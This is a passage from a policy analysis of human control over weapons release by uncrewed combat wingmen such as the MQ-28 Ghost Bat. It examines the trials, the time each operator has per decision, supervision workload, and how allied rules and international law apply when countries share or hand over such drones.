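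The source of the target's identification is also partly unclear. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* noted that neither Boeing nor Australia had said whether the Ghost Bat could have identified and tracked the Phoenix without help. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, published the day after the shot, could not determine whether the drone had used its own sensors or a data link. Photographs from the trial did not show the infrared sensor that some Ghost Bats carry on the nose. Boeing's account establishes that the Super Hornet provided the targeting data, but not whether the battle manager checked the target independently on the E-7A's radar or accepted the Super Hornet's identification.

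Boeing claimed that the mission displayed "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities", but Ferguson told Arthur that the December trial deliberately covered only the engage and assess links, and that the earlier one had covered the rest. Ferguson's version fits the details better, because the public accounts contain no case of a Ghost Bat finding a real target with its own sensors and then attacking it.

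Wing Commander Phil Parsons told the Australian Department of Defence (2025) that the shot went from idea to execution in nine months, while Boeing said the work took under eight. This pace shows how soon an air force could change what a wingman carries after lawyers have reviewed an earlier version.

### The bomb release

On 1 December 2026, Boeing announced that the Ghost Bat had dropped its first bomb, a small satellite-guided glide bomb called the GBU-39/B, over the US Navy's Point Mugu range in California. The aircraft took off, manoeuvred to its release position and landed by itself. The position let it release the bomb at a distance, with less exposure to simulated threats. A Boeing operator at a ground station then authorized the attack, and the aircraft dropped the bomb on what Boeing called "a designated ground target" (Australian Defence Magazine, *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully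 executes first air-to-ground strike*, 2026).

The order of events differs slightly from the missile shot and favours the operator, because here the aircraft had reached its release position before the person authorized anything. The approval therefore probably did not have to last long. In the missile shot, the fourth command was to fire once conditions were right, which could in principle have left an approval open for minutes.

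Nobody has disclosed who designated the target, what it was or how it was detected. Detection may not have been necessary, because someone could have entered the coordinates of a known point on the range before take-off. Newdick and Rogoway point out that the company also did not disclose the conditions of release. The bomb in the company's video was inert, and a crewed Super Hornet accompanied the aircraft as it left the base.

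The date of the GBU-39 drop is also uncertain. Boeing's *MQ-28 logs first international flights in allied airspace* (2026) reported three completed flights at Point Mugu in May. D'Urso (2026) notes in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Releases GBU-39 Small Diameter Bomb for the First Time* that the December announcement also mentioned three flights. The drop may therefore have happened on one of the spring flights, months before the company announced it, or on a later flight.

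| | E-7A control trial, 2025 | Missile shot, December 2025 | Bomb release, announced December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who detected and tracked the target** | Not disclosed; the target may have been digital | The Super Hornet | Not disclosed; the target may have been a known point |
| **Who authorized the attack** | Not disclosed; no live weapon | An operator aboard the E-7A | A Boeing operator at a ground station |
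| **Who or what released the weapon** | No live release | Software, within firing parameters | The aircraft, after authorization |
| **What the software did alone** | Flew two aircraft | Flew the patrol and the intercept, timed the launch | Flew to the release position, landed |
| **Main gap in the public account** | How the operator approved simulated shots | How long the approval lasted | What the operator saw before approving |

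### In the loop or only on it

After the missile shot, The Strategist's *Air-to-air shot a momentous step forward for the Ghost Bat* pictured Ghost Bats flying ahead as "missile trucks" while crews in fighters and radar aircraft command them from behind. The crews would be "on the loop", overseeing and managing, but not "in the loop as remote pilots". That label seems to contradict the one Ferguson used in 2024, when he described the aircraft as designed for an "operator-in-the-loop" approach, according to The Aviationist.

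Most of the contradiction comes from how sources use the same terms. The Strategist's article uses "in the loop" to mean steering the aircraft, not approving attacks, which a battle manager can do without touching the flight controls. In the usual sense, both weapon trials had a person in the loop. "Autonomous" causes similar confusion. Szondy (2026), in *Boeing’s Ghost Bat drone drops first precision bomb over California*, describes the aircraft as dropping its bomb autonomously, and Boeing called the missile shot an autonomous engagement, although a person had authorized both.

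Even so, people would probably approve fewer shots in the future the article describes. Conroy wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft, so two fighters could arrive with six wingmen. Whoever directs the wingmen will have less time for each one, and watching attacks is less work than approving them.

Jamming also gives commanders a reason to approve shots in advance, as in case B. The Strategist's article warns that an enemy might jam the data links a Ghost Bat depends on for target information, and suggests that later versions could carry their own sensors. A Ghost Bat with its own radar could find the target despite the jamming, but it still couldn't receive a commander's approval.

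The operators seem to have had working links throughout the trials, since Boeing mentioned no jamming. The trials therefore support the claim that a person *can* approve each attack by a wingman when communications work, but they provide no evidence on what the RAAF would do if the links failed.

### How much time a person has

Suppose a wingman and an enemy fighter fly straight at each other, each at Mach 0.9, or nine-tenths of the speed of sound. At high altitude that is about 270 metres per second, so the gap closes at about 540 metres per second. If they start 60 kilometres apart, they meet after about 111 seconds.

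That is nearly two minutes, which is plenty for one decision. Now suppose one battle manager has two such targets at once, and then six, and judges them in turn, giving each an equal share of the time.

| | Two targets | Six targets |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each decision | 56 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Distance left when the last decision begins | 30 km | 10 km |
| Time for each if all decisions must come before 30 km | 28 seconds | 9 seconds |

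The second row may matter more than the first because, with six targets, the battle manager doesn't reach the last one until the enemy is 10 kilometres away and has probably fired already. The third row is therefore more realistic. It has the wingman launch well before the aircraft meet, which gives the missile time to reach its target. That leaves nine seconds for each decision, including any delay in the data link.

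For comparison, a fighter crew defending Israel against the Iranian attack of April 2024 fired within about 20 seconds of its first radar lock, according to the trailer transcribed in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Dangerous Game*. The crew was looking at only one target. Nine seconds is still longer than the three to five seconds that a participant in the German ethics panel called usual. But a pilot who decides in five seconds has normally been following the same target for some time, whereas a battle manager going down a list has to assess each situation from scratch.

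The example is pessimistic in a few ways. An E-7A's radar can see much further than 60 kilometres, so the battle manager could start identifying targets earlier. Starting at 120 kilometres would double each time listed in the first row. If the wingman turns side-on to the enemy, the gap closes at roughly half the speed for a while. The enemy may also fly in formations that the American directive allows one decision to cover.

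It optimistically assumes that the six decisions are the battle manager's only work. The battle manager also has to direct the fighters and keep the tankers in the right place. Some of the tracks may also be airliners, and identifying an airliner takes longer than confirming a bomber.

The time pressure is mostly on identifying targets, since pressing a button takes only a second. Letting software choose when to launch, as in the missile shot, also saves the operator from watching for the right range and angle. So time pressure is a good reason to have a person approve the target early and let the wingman choose when to fire. It is a weaker reason to let the wingman choose the target, because software that has to identify six aircraft in 111 seconds can process the evidence faster than a person but has the same incomplete evidence to work from.

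### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Boeing's announcement of the E-7A trial didn't include measurements of how busy the operator was, what else they had to do or how many mistakes occurred. The useful measurements come from experiments with other systems.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in the journal *Presence*, directly compared approval with oversight. Twelve people looked for targets with one, two or four simulated drones under three conditions. In the first, they controlled the drones manually. In the second, called management by consent, the software proposed an action and waited for the person to agree. In the third, management by exception, the software acted unless the person objected. The software's advice was always right for half the participants and right 95 percent of the time for the rest, who were not told this.

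Management by consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives. This is some evidence for keeping a person in the loop, because people who have to agree to each action may pay more attention than people who only have to object. But the experiment had only twelve participants, none of whom faced an enemy fighter, and it tested no more than four drones, while Conroy's ratio would put six drones behind two fighters.

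In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, performance dropped significantly on three measures, as did the operators' awareness of the situation. The results suggested that performance starts to suffer once an operator is busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

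The Navy operators chose which missile to send to a target but did not have to work out whether the target was an airliner, so their results do not show that a battle manager can run 12 Ghost Bats. The 70 percent figure probably applies better to this case. In the timing example with six targets, the battle manager is busy 100 percent of the time, with no time for a radio call or a second look.

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) gives a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can manage. The number is the time a robot can work alone plus the time the person must then spend on it, divided by the second time. If a Ghost Bat can patrol alone for five minutes and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one person can manage (300 + 20) / 20, or 16 aircraft. In a fight, the same aircraft might need 20 seconds of attention after only 40 seconds alone,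 which would reduce the number to three. These times are invented, but they show why a successful patrol with two aircraft, or even ten, doesn't establish how many a person can manage in combat.

The formula also assumes that the demands arrive one after another. Enemy fighters tend to arrive together.

At the other extreme, *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) found that one person could. In an American military exercise at an urban training site, one commander supervised more than 100 small drones and ground robots. The commander's estimated workload exceeded the overload threshold at times, but not for most of the exercise. The commander assigned tactics to the swarm and did not approve each robot's actions. This supports the people who want battle managers on the loop, since one person could supervise that many machines when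 nobody had to make each decision, but it is not evidence that a person could judge 100 attacks.

Displays also affect these limits. Boeing (2026) reported that a Ghost Bat took part in Exercise Valiant Shield in the Pacific in June 2026, alongside American fighters and radar aircraft. The officer in the back seat of an F-15EX, a possible drone controller, told TWZ (*F-15EX and Ghost Bat team up over Pacific during Valiant Shield*) that its large customizable display made it much easier to combine data than the F-15E's four old monochrome screens. This is one officer's opinion, and it concerns the fighter's missions in general. Still, an air force that wants a person to approve each target has to show that person the evidence in a form that is quick to read, and a limit measured with one display may not hold for another.

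Together, the experiments make it plausible that one battle manager could properly approve the targets of two to four wingmen. Six simultaneous decisions look doubtful without earlier identification or more operators. An E-7A carries several battle managers, and dividing six wingmen among three of them would restore the 56 seconds. But the RAAF has only six E-7As, according to The Aviationist, so it could not rely on having three spare operators wherever Ghost Bats were fighting.

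### What a test range leaves out

At Woomera, everyone knew that the Phoenix was the target. QinetiQ, a defence company, launched it for that purpose over a controlled range, and as far as is publicly known, no other aircraft could have been mistaken for it. The missile would not have flown without the operator's authorization, but the operator did not have to judge whether the track on the screen was an enemy, which is the judgment that matters most in combat.

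The trials showed that a Ghost Bat can fly to a firing position by itself, use targeting data from another aircraft, wait for authorization and then hit a cooperative target. Weapon release with a person in the loop is therefore practical with present equipment. This counts against the claim that a wingman is useless under such a rule, but nobody jammed the link and only one target appeared. The American trials have the same limits. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* reports that a YFQ-44A, an American wingman, fired an AIM-120 over empty airspace at a target that existed only digitally.

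It's also unclear whether the approvals reflect how Australia intends to fight. A test range would normally require a person to authorize any live release to keep people clear of the weapon, whatever the air force planned to do in a war. Boeing's Colin Miller said after the bomb drop that the aircraft can adapt to new missions "while keeping humans firmly in control". That is accurate for the trial, but the same software could presumably accept a broader authorization if a customer asked for one.

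The small number of trials also limits the evidence. A system that fails half the time would still have a 50 percent chance of succeeding in a single missile shot. Rare mistakes are even harder to rule out. To be 95 percent confident that software mislabels fewer than one aircraft in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent identifications without an error. By September 2025 the Ghost Bats had flown just over 130 sorties. Chappell also mentioned more than 20,000 hours of testing with a digital twin, a computer model of the aircraft. Simulation is the only affordable way to run enough trials, but it tests the software only against the confusing situations that the simulator's builders thought to include.

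Operators in a scheduled trial also know that something is about to happen. In the *Dangerous Game* trailer, aircrew describe a couple of hours when nothing seemed to be happening, followed by an hour-long fight in which they tried to "kill whatever we could". A battle manager in that position would be tired and surprised, and would probably be more likely to accept whatever label the software gave.

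Testers could run a better trial without a live missile by putting an operator in an E-7A with six wingmen, some of them digital, and sending in a mix of tracks without revealing which were hostile. One track could simulate an airliner with a failed transponder. The testers would jam the link halfway through and count how many wrong targets the operator approved, how many hostile tracks got past, and how both figures changed as the decisions came faster. Boeing and the RAAF already have most of the equipment, since the 2025 trial mixed real and digital Ghost Bats under one operator.

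## Whose rules apply when allies share aircraft or fly together

Australia used its own fighter and radar aircraft for the Ghost Bat's missile shot, so only Australian rules on weapons release applied. In a war alongside allies, several countries' rules could apply to the same drone. Governments share uncrewed aircraft in three main ways, and their rules overlap at a different moment in each.

- **Joint development.** Partners design one aircraft, as in GCAP. They have to agree on what the software can do years before anyone uses it.
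- **Purchase.** One state buys an aircraft that another designed. The buyer's rule then has to fit existing software, so it matters a great deal whether the buyer can change that software.
- **Handover.** A crew from one country passes control of a drone to a crew from another in flight. Nobody can rewrite the software at that point, and the new crew may have only seconds to work out what it is allowed to do.

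### Germany's search for a fighter partner

Since the joint FCAS fighter project collapsed, Germany has had to decide whom to develop its next fighter with. Defence Minister Boris Pistorius wants to choose by the end of March 2027 between joining GCAP and starting a new European project with Spain and possibly Sweden, according to *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (Linnemann, 2026). The choice was still open on 6 December, when *$87 Billion Defense Prize Hangs Over Germany's Next-Generation Fighter Jet Decision* (Prior, 2026) valued it at €80 billion or more.

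Officials in the ministry seem to prefer Sweden and Spain. A leaked internal paper argues that the three countries have very similar military requirements and suggests a joint venture between Airbus and Sweden's Saab (Linnemann, *Schweden oder Briten*, 2026). Linnemann cautions that someone may have leaked the paper to strengthen Germany's position in talks with the GCAP countries. Volker Mayer-Lay, who follows the air force for the CDU in parliament, also favours Sweden and Spain and would consider including Canada, according to hartpunkt's *Kampfflugzeugentwicklung* (2026). The main drawback is that a new aircraft would arrive in the early 2040s, whereas GCAP is due in service in 2035.

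The public debate is about schedules, leadership and shares of the work. No public document on either option addresses human control over weapons release, but the choice would affect it. Germany, Spain and Sweden have sponsored the two-tier papers at the UN, while Italy is the only GCAP member to have done so, so the Swedish option would start with more agreement among its partners. The advantage is small, because those papers do not settle what a wingman does when it loses its link.

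Germany's status in GCAP would also matter. The Financial Times reported in November that Italy's defence minister opposed an equal role for Germany and proposed that it become an observer. Rome denied this and described observer status as a first step towards full membership. Linnemann notes that an observer has no part in designing or developing the fighter. German officials might therefore learn how its displays and data links handle an approval to attack without being able to change them.

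Canada has accepted observer status in GCAP. Politico reported a deal in July 2026, according to Shephard's *Canadian observer status reinforces GCAP’s strength in emerging ‘middle power’ bloc*. No public document on that status covers weapons release. If Canada later orders the fighter, it will be in much the same position as any other buyer.

### Buying an aircraft and changing its software

The Ghost Bat is the clearest example of a wingman for sale. In March 2026, Rheinmetall and Boeing Australia offered Germany a version they could modify to meet its "sovereign requirements", for deployment by 2029 (Rheinmetall, 2026). Rheinmetall's planned integration hub would let German companies fit their own equipment and mission software. Germany has since dropped its plan for a quick purchase, but the two companies still intend to compete.

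German engineers at such a hub could build a national rule into an imported aircraft. They might, for example, make every approval expire after 20 seconds or remove the mode in which software selects targets. They would need access to the code that controls weapons release, which a manufacturer can keep closed even if it opens the rest of its mission software. The companies have not publicly explained which parts Germany could change, or linked the hub to human control.

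Germany is also acquiring software that does not depend on Boeing. CPM Defence Network's *Softwarekern* (2026) reports that in November the German procurement office took over the source code of MissionOSBw, an operating system from Helsing that will connect uncrewed combat aircraft and sensors. MissionOSBw is the core of CFSN, a national project worth more than €220 million that parliament's budget committee approved in July. The project also includes two experimental uncrewed aircraft and two ground control stations. The state may adapt the code itself, and companies can develop and test separate modules for radar, sensor processing or autonomy.

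With this design, Germany could leave a target-selection module out of its aircraft, which is a firmer limit than switching it off, but it could add the module quickly in a crisis. The procurement office's announcement does not mention who must approve an attack. Parliament may have few chances to ask, because ministry documents from June suggested that a second stage in 2027 would not need a new vote, according to The Next Web's *Germany wants Helsing to build the brain of its next air war* (2026).

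Australia wants the Ghost Bat to carry European weapons. In February 2026 Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, said the government was exploring a long-range British weapon, partly to make the aircraft "export-ready for multiple nations" (Kadidal, in *Australia explores European weapons integration for Ghost Bat*). Conroy did not name the weapon or discuss who would authorize its use.

Longer range makes an early approval riskier. A missile averaging 1,000 metres per second would take two and a half minutes to fly 150 kilometres, and an airliner covers about 35 kilometres in that time. An air force that had accepted its approval rules for a shorter-range missile would have to review them, even if the aircraft and its software had barely changed.

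### What the surviving FCAS network would have to carry

The FCAS partners still plan to share a network and keep working on remote carriers. On 10 June, Chancellor Merz refocused Franco-German cooperation on the combat cloud, which is meant to provide command and control over air, land, sea and space (Tran, 2026, in *From Fighter to Cloud*).

A different company leads work on remote carriers in each country, according to a table by DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations: Airbus in Germany, which leads overall and on heavy carriers, MBDA in France, which leads on light ones, and SATNUS in Spain. Each country also built a national program around the common system. A French pilot might therefore one day send a task to a German drone over a network that engineers in three countries built.

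Besides the target's position, an order to attack would need to state who approved it, which target or class of targets it covers, when it expires, and whether it remains valid if the controller changes. If a French commander authorizes attacks on a class of targets and the German drone accepts only orders for individual targets, the drone should reject the order and report the rejection, so that the commander does not count on protection the drone will not provide.

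The common standard that France and Germany promised in July could include these items without requiring either country to adopt the other's rule. No public document on the network describes how it would transmit an approval or its withdrawal.

### Four ways to reconcile national rules

The simplest aircraft to build would follow the strictest partner's rule. If Japan's promise means that a person must choose each target, for instance, a wingman it built with Britain and Italy would have no mode in which software chose them. Testers would have one version to check, and pilots would know what every aircraft in the formation could do. But all three air forces would lose the use of their wingmen as soon as an enemy jammed the links, and Britain would give up a mode it considers lawful. The partners would also struggle to establish whose rule is strictest, because Italy has published none and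 Japan's has two plausible readings.

National settings on a shared airframe avoid that argument. Each country could choose how long an approval lasts, whether a second shot needs a new one and what happens when the link fails. The F-35 is a good precedent. Its users load data files that help the aircraft recognize threats, so countries flying the same fighter can already differ in how its software identifies what it detects. Britain and Australia share a laboratory in Florida that prepares such files.

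Testing becomes harder, however, because five settings with three values each give 243 combinations. If each of three countries fixes its own combination and forbids crews to mix them, testers have three to check, plus any that a country adopts later. Japan's guideline applies to development, so it would still cover Japan's work on a mode that selects targets even if Japan disabled that mode on its own aircraft. Britain would probably have to build that mode separately.

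The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* describes a similar difficulty with undersea drones. Australia, Britain and the United States approach software assurance and certification differently, and the paper warns that without common standards, working together could cause friction. Systems that learn from different data may also behave differently in the same conditions, which erodes trust. The friction may be milder for wingmen because certification is further along in aviation than at sea, though aviation authorities have much more experience certifying airworthiness than certifying that an aircraft will recognize an enemy.

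A government can instead leave the aircraft unmodified and restrict its missions. German Tornados flew only reconnaissance in the campaign against Islamic State, while allies dropped bombs. These restrictions need no new software, and a government can announce them in a day. But they slow planning, because a commander has to match each task to a country that will accept it.

They can also keep a country from releasing weapons itself while leaving it involved in the harm its allies' strikes cause. In March 2017 German Tornados photographed a former school near Raqqa shortly before the coalition bombed it, reportedly killing dozens of civilians sheltering there. A wingman limited to reconnaissance would create the same problem faster, since its target data could reach an armed drone within a second.

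The last method is to give a national officer a veto. Coalition air headquarters have long included "red card holders", who can refuse on their government's behalf to let their country's forces take part in an attack. This suits targets that planners choose hours ahead, but it may be too slow for air combat. With six aircraft approaching, a battle manager might have nine seconds for each decision. If the officer needed five of those seconds, everyone else would have four.

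The veto works better in case B than in case A. Before take-off, a red card holder could have time to check a ten-minute authorization against the map and the airline schedules, but could hardly examine each target during the flight. A government that relied on the veto might therefore find the broader order easier to supervise, although that order leaves more of the choice to software.

| Method | Certification | Speed | Trust |
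|---|---|---|---|
| **One common rule** | One version to test, but long negotiations first | Slow in a large fight; no fire under jamming | High, as long as nobody adds a mode later |
| **National settings** | A test program for each country's version | No delay in the air | Depends on allies disclosing their settings and changes |
| **Restrictions on missions** | Nothing new | Slower planning and fewer aircraft for some tasks | Allies know the limit, but may resent it |
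| **National veto** | Nothing new in the aircraft; a reliable link to the officer | Workable before take-off, too slow for single shots | Reassures the officer's own government more than its allies |

National settings look like the most practical option for partners developing an aircraft, because governments that have not agreed on a rule in Geneva are unlikely to agree on one in a fighter program. Buyers can use them too if the seller provides access. Neither settings nor restrictions are enough for a handover, when two sets of rules apply to the same aircraft within seconds of each other.

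### What the law requires of allies

Each state in a coalition remains bound by its own treaties, and its officers remain subject to its own law. International law does not give one ally's rules priority over another's. An Australian battle manager, for example, cannot authorize a German pilot to do something German law forbids.

Legal reviews are also separate for each state. An Article 36 review tests a weapon only against the rules that bind the reviewing state, so two allies can review the same wingman and properly reach different conclusions. A buyer may use the seller's test results, but it cannot adopt the seller's conclusion, especially if it changes the software. If Australia puts a British missile on the Ghost Bat, it has to review a weapon that Britain may have approved for a very different aircraft.

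It is less clear whether a state must review a drone that it only borrows in flight. Article 36 covers the "acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. A country whose pilot controls an Australian drone for twenty minutes has not acquired it. But if the country trains its pilots to fire weapons from other countries' drones, it has arguably adopted a new method of warfare. Conducting the review before the first armed exercise would be safer.

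Allies can also be responsible for helping each other break the law. The standard rule is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A state is responsible for assisting another's unlawful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful for the assisting state to commit. The International Court of Justice treated this as customary law in 2007. Lawyers still disagree about whether the assisting state must also intend to help.

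Both conditions limit how far the rule can protect human control. A state that supplies a drone without knowing it will be misused does not break the rule if an ally later misuses it. And the national rules on who approves a target are nearly all policy, so an ally that breaks its own policy with an Australian drone has not broken international law, and Australia has not assisted an unlawful act. This would be different if the ally attacked civilians, or if Australia handed over a drone knowing that its software often mistook airliners for bombers.

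The Geneva Conventions add a duty to "ensure respect" for humanitarian law. The ICRC reads this as requiring states to try to prevent violations by their partners, while the United States reads it more narrowly. Under the ICRC's reading, if Australian officers learned that an ally's pilots were approving targets without examining them, Australia would have to object and, if that failed, might have to stop handing over its drones.

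A future treaty on autonomous weapons would create a more serious problem, because some allies would probably not join it. The closest precedent is the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which binds all seven allies but not the United States. It forbids its members to use cluster munitions or help anyone else use them. By itself, this ban could have made many joint operations with American forces legally risky.

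Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions lets members take part in military operations with countries outside the convention that might use these weapons. Members still may not use cluster munitions themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of munition is within their exclusive control. They must also make their best efforts to discourage others from using them.

Critics think the clause weakened the ban, and Canada's 2014 law gives their view some support. It allows Canadian officers in joint operations to direct or authorize activities that may involve an ally's cluster munitions. Earl Turcotte, who had led Canada's delegation in the negotiations, publicly opposed the bill. Defenders of the clause argue that some close American allies might not have joined without it, and that members still had to give up their own stocks.

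A similar clause for wingmen would let a Japanese pilot fly beside an American drone that selects its own targets, but not authorize it to select them. This clause would be harder to apply because a commander can change a wingman's mode in flight, whereas ground crews can see a cluster bomb before take-off. A pilot who asked an American controller to "clear the area" might not know whether a person or software would choose the targets. The word "expressly" would protect a pilot who made such a vague request. A good clause would therefore require allies to tell each other which mode their aircraft were using.

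### An Australian drone under an allied pilot

Suppose an Australian battle manager aboard an E-7A controls an armed Ghost Bat and hands control to an allied fighter pilot whose government requires its forces to approve each target individually. No ally has clearly published such a rule, though Japan's promise, read strictly, comes close. Suppose also that Australia's orders for the operation allow both case A and case B.

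Control of the aircraft, data about a target, and authorization to attack can each pass between the two crews separately. Australia's limits stay with the drone because they are in its software and in the terms of Australia's loan. An attack after the handover would therefore have to comply with both governments' rules.

Case A is easy if the pilot takes control first. The pilot examines the track, approves that one aircraft as a target and leaves the timing of the launch to the drone. The battle manager has no authority over that shot unless the allies have agreed on a veto.

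Deciding whose rules apply becomes harder if the battle manager approved the target before the handover, because the approval then comes from another country's forces. The pilot's government could agree in advance to recognize Australian approvals, much as countries recognize each other's pilot licences. Without such an agreement, the handover should cancel the approval. If the pilot then needs 20 seconds to assess the target, a drone and an enemy aircraft flying head-on at Mach 0.9 each will close by almost 11 kilometres. The battle manager could avoid the delay by keeping control until the drone has launched its missile.

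In case B, suppose the battle manager hands the drone to the pilot three minutes into the ten-minute authorization. The pilot may not give such an authorization, and letting the remaining seven minutes run would in substance break the same rule. The pilot can refuse control of the drone, or accept it once the authorization is cancelled and then approve each target individually.

If control passes to the new pilot before the old order is cancelled, an enemy could jam the link after the first message and block the second. The drone would then keep selecting targets under the old order, and the pilot nominally in control could not reach it. A safer design would suspend the order, transfer control and wait for the new pilot's confirmation before accepting a new authorization. If any message failed to arrive, the drone would hold its fire. Boeing and the RAAF have not published what the Ghost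 Bat does in this situation.

The battle manager might prefer to keep control of the drone and use case B while the allied fighter flies nearby. The pilot then authorizes nothing, but the fighter's radar may supply the tracks from which the drone chooses, as a Super Hornet supplied the target data in the missile shot. A rule on approving targets does not clearly forbid that, so the pilot's government would need a separate rule on sharing data with drones that select their own targets. It would also want to be sure that the drone could not mistake the allied fighter for an enemy.

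If the drone shoots down an airliner, the state whose officer authorized the attack is primarily responsible, but the other state may also be responsible for its own mistakes.

| Situation | Who may authorize the attack | Who answers for the error |
|---|---|---|
| **Case A, approved after the handover** | The allied pilot | The pilot's state; Australia as well if it knew of a fault in the software and kept quiet |
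| **Case A, approved before the handover** | The battle manager, if both governments let the approval stand | Australia for the approval; the pilot's state if the pilot had reason and time to stop the attack |
| **Case B, Australia keeps the drone** | The battle manager | Australia; the pilot's state if its forces passed on data they knew to be unreliable |
| **Case B, the pilot has control** | Nobody, under the pilot's national rule | Both, if Australia failed to cancel the order and the pilot knowingly let it run |

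These are likely answers about states, and the law is not settled. An individual would be much harder to convict, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a pilot who honestly believed a false label would usually have neither. A pilot who broke the national rule on approvals might still face discipline at home. Boeing's liability for faulty software would depend largely on its contracts.

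The investigation of a 2016 coalition airstrike suggests how such an inquiry might end. That September, American, Australian, British and Danish aircraft took part in an attack near Deir ez-Zor, Syria, that killed Syrian government soldiers the coalition had mistaken for Islamic State fighters. An Australian E-7A was also involved. The American-led investigation found human errors in identifying the target but no unlawful conduct. All the aircraft that attacked had human crews, aboard or at remote controls, but no one in the chain caught the mistake in time to prevent the attack.

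With a wingman, investigators would also need to know what label the software gave the airliner, which country's sensors supplied the track and who had control at each second. The records could be spread across an Australian radar aircraft, an allied fighter and a drone built by Boeing, and each owner might have reasons to keep its records secret. Before the first joint patrol, the allies would have to agree on what to record and who may see it.
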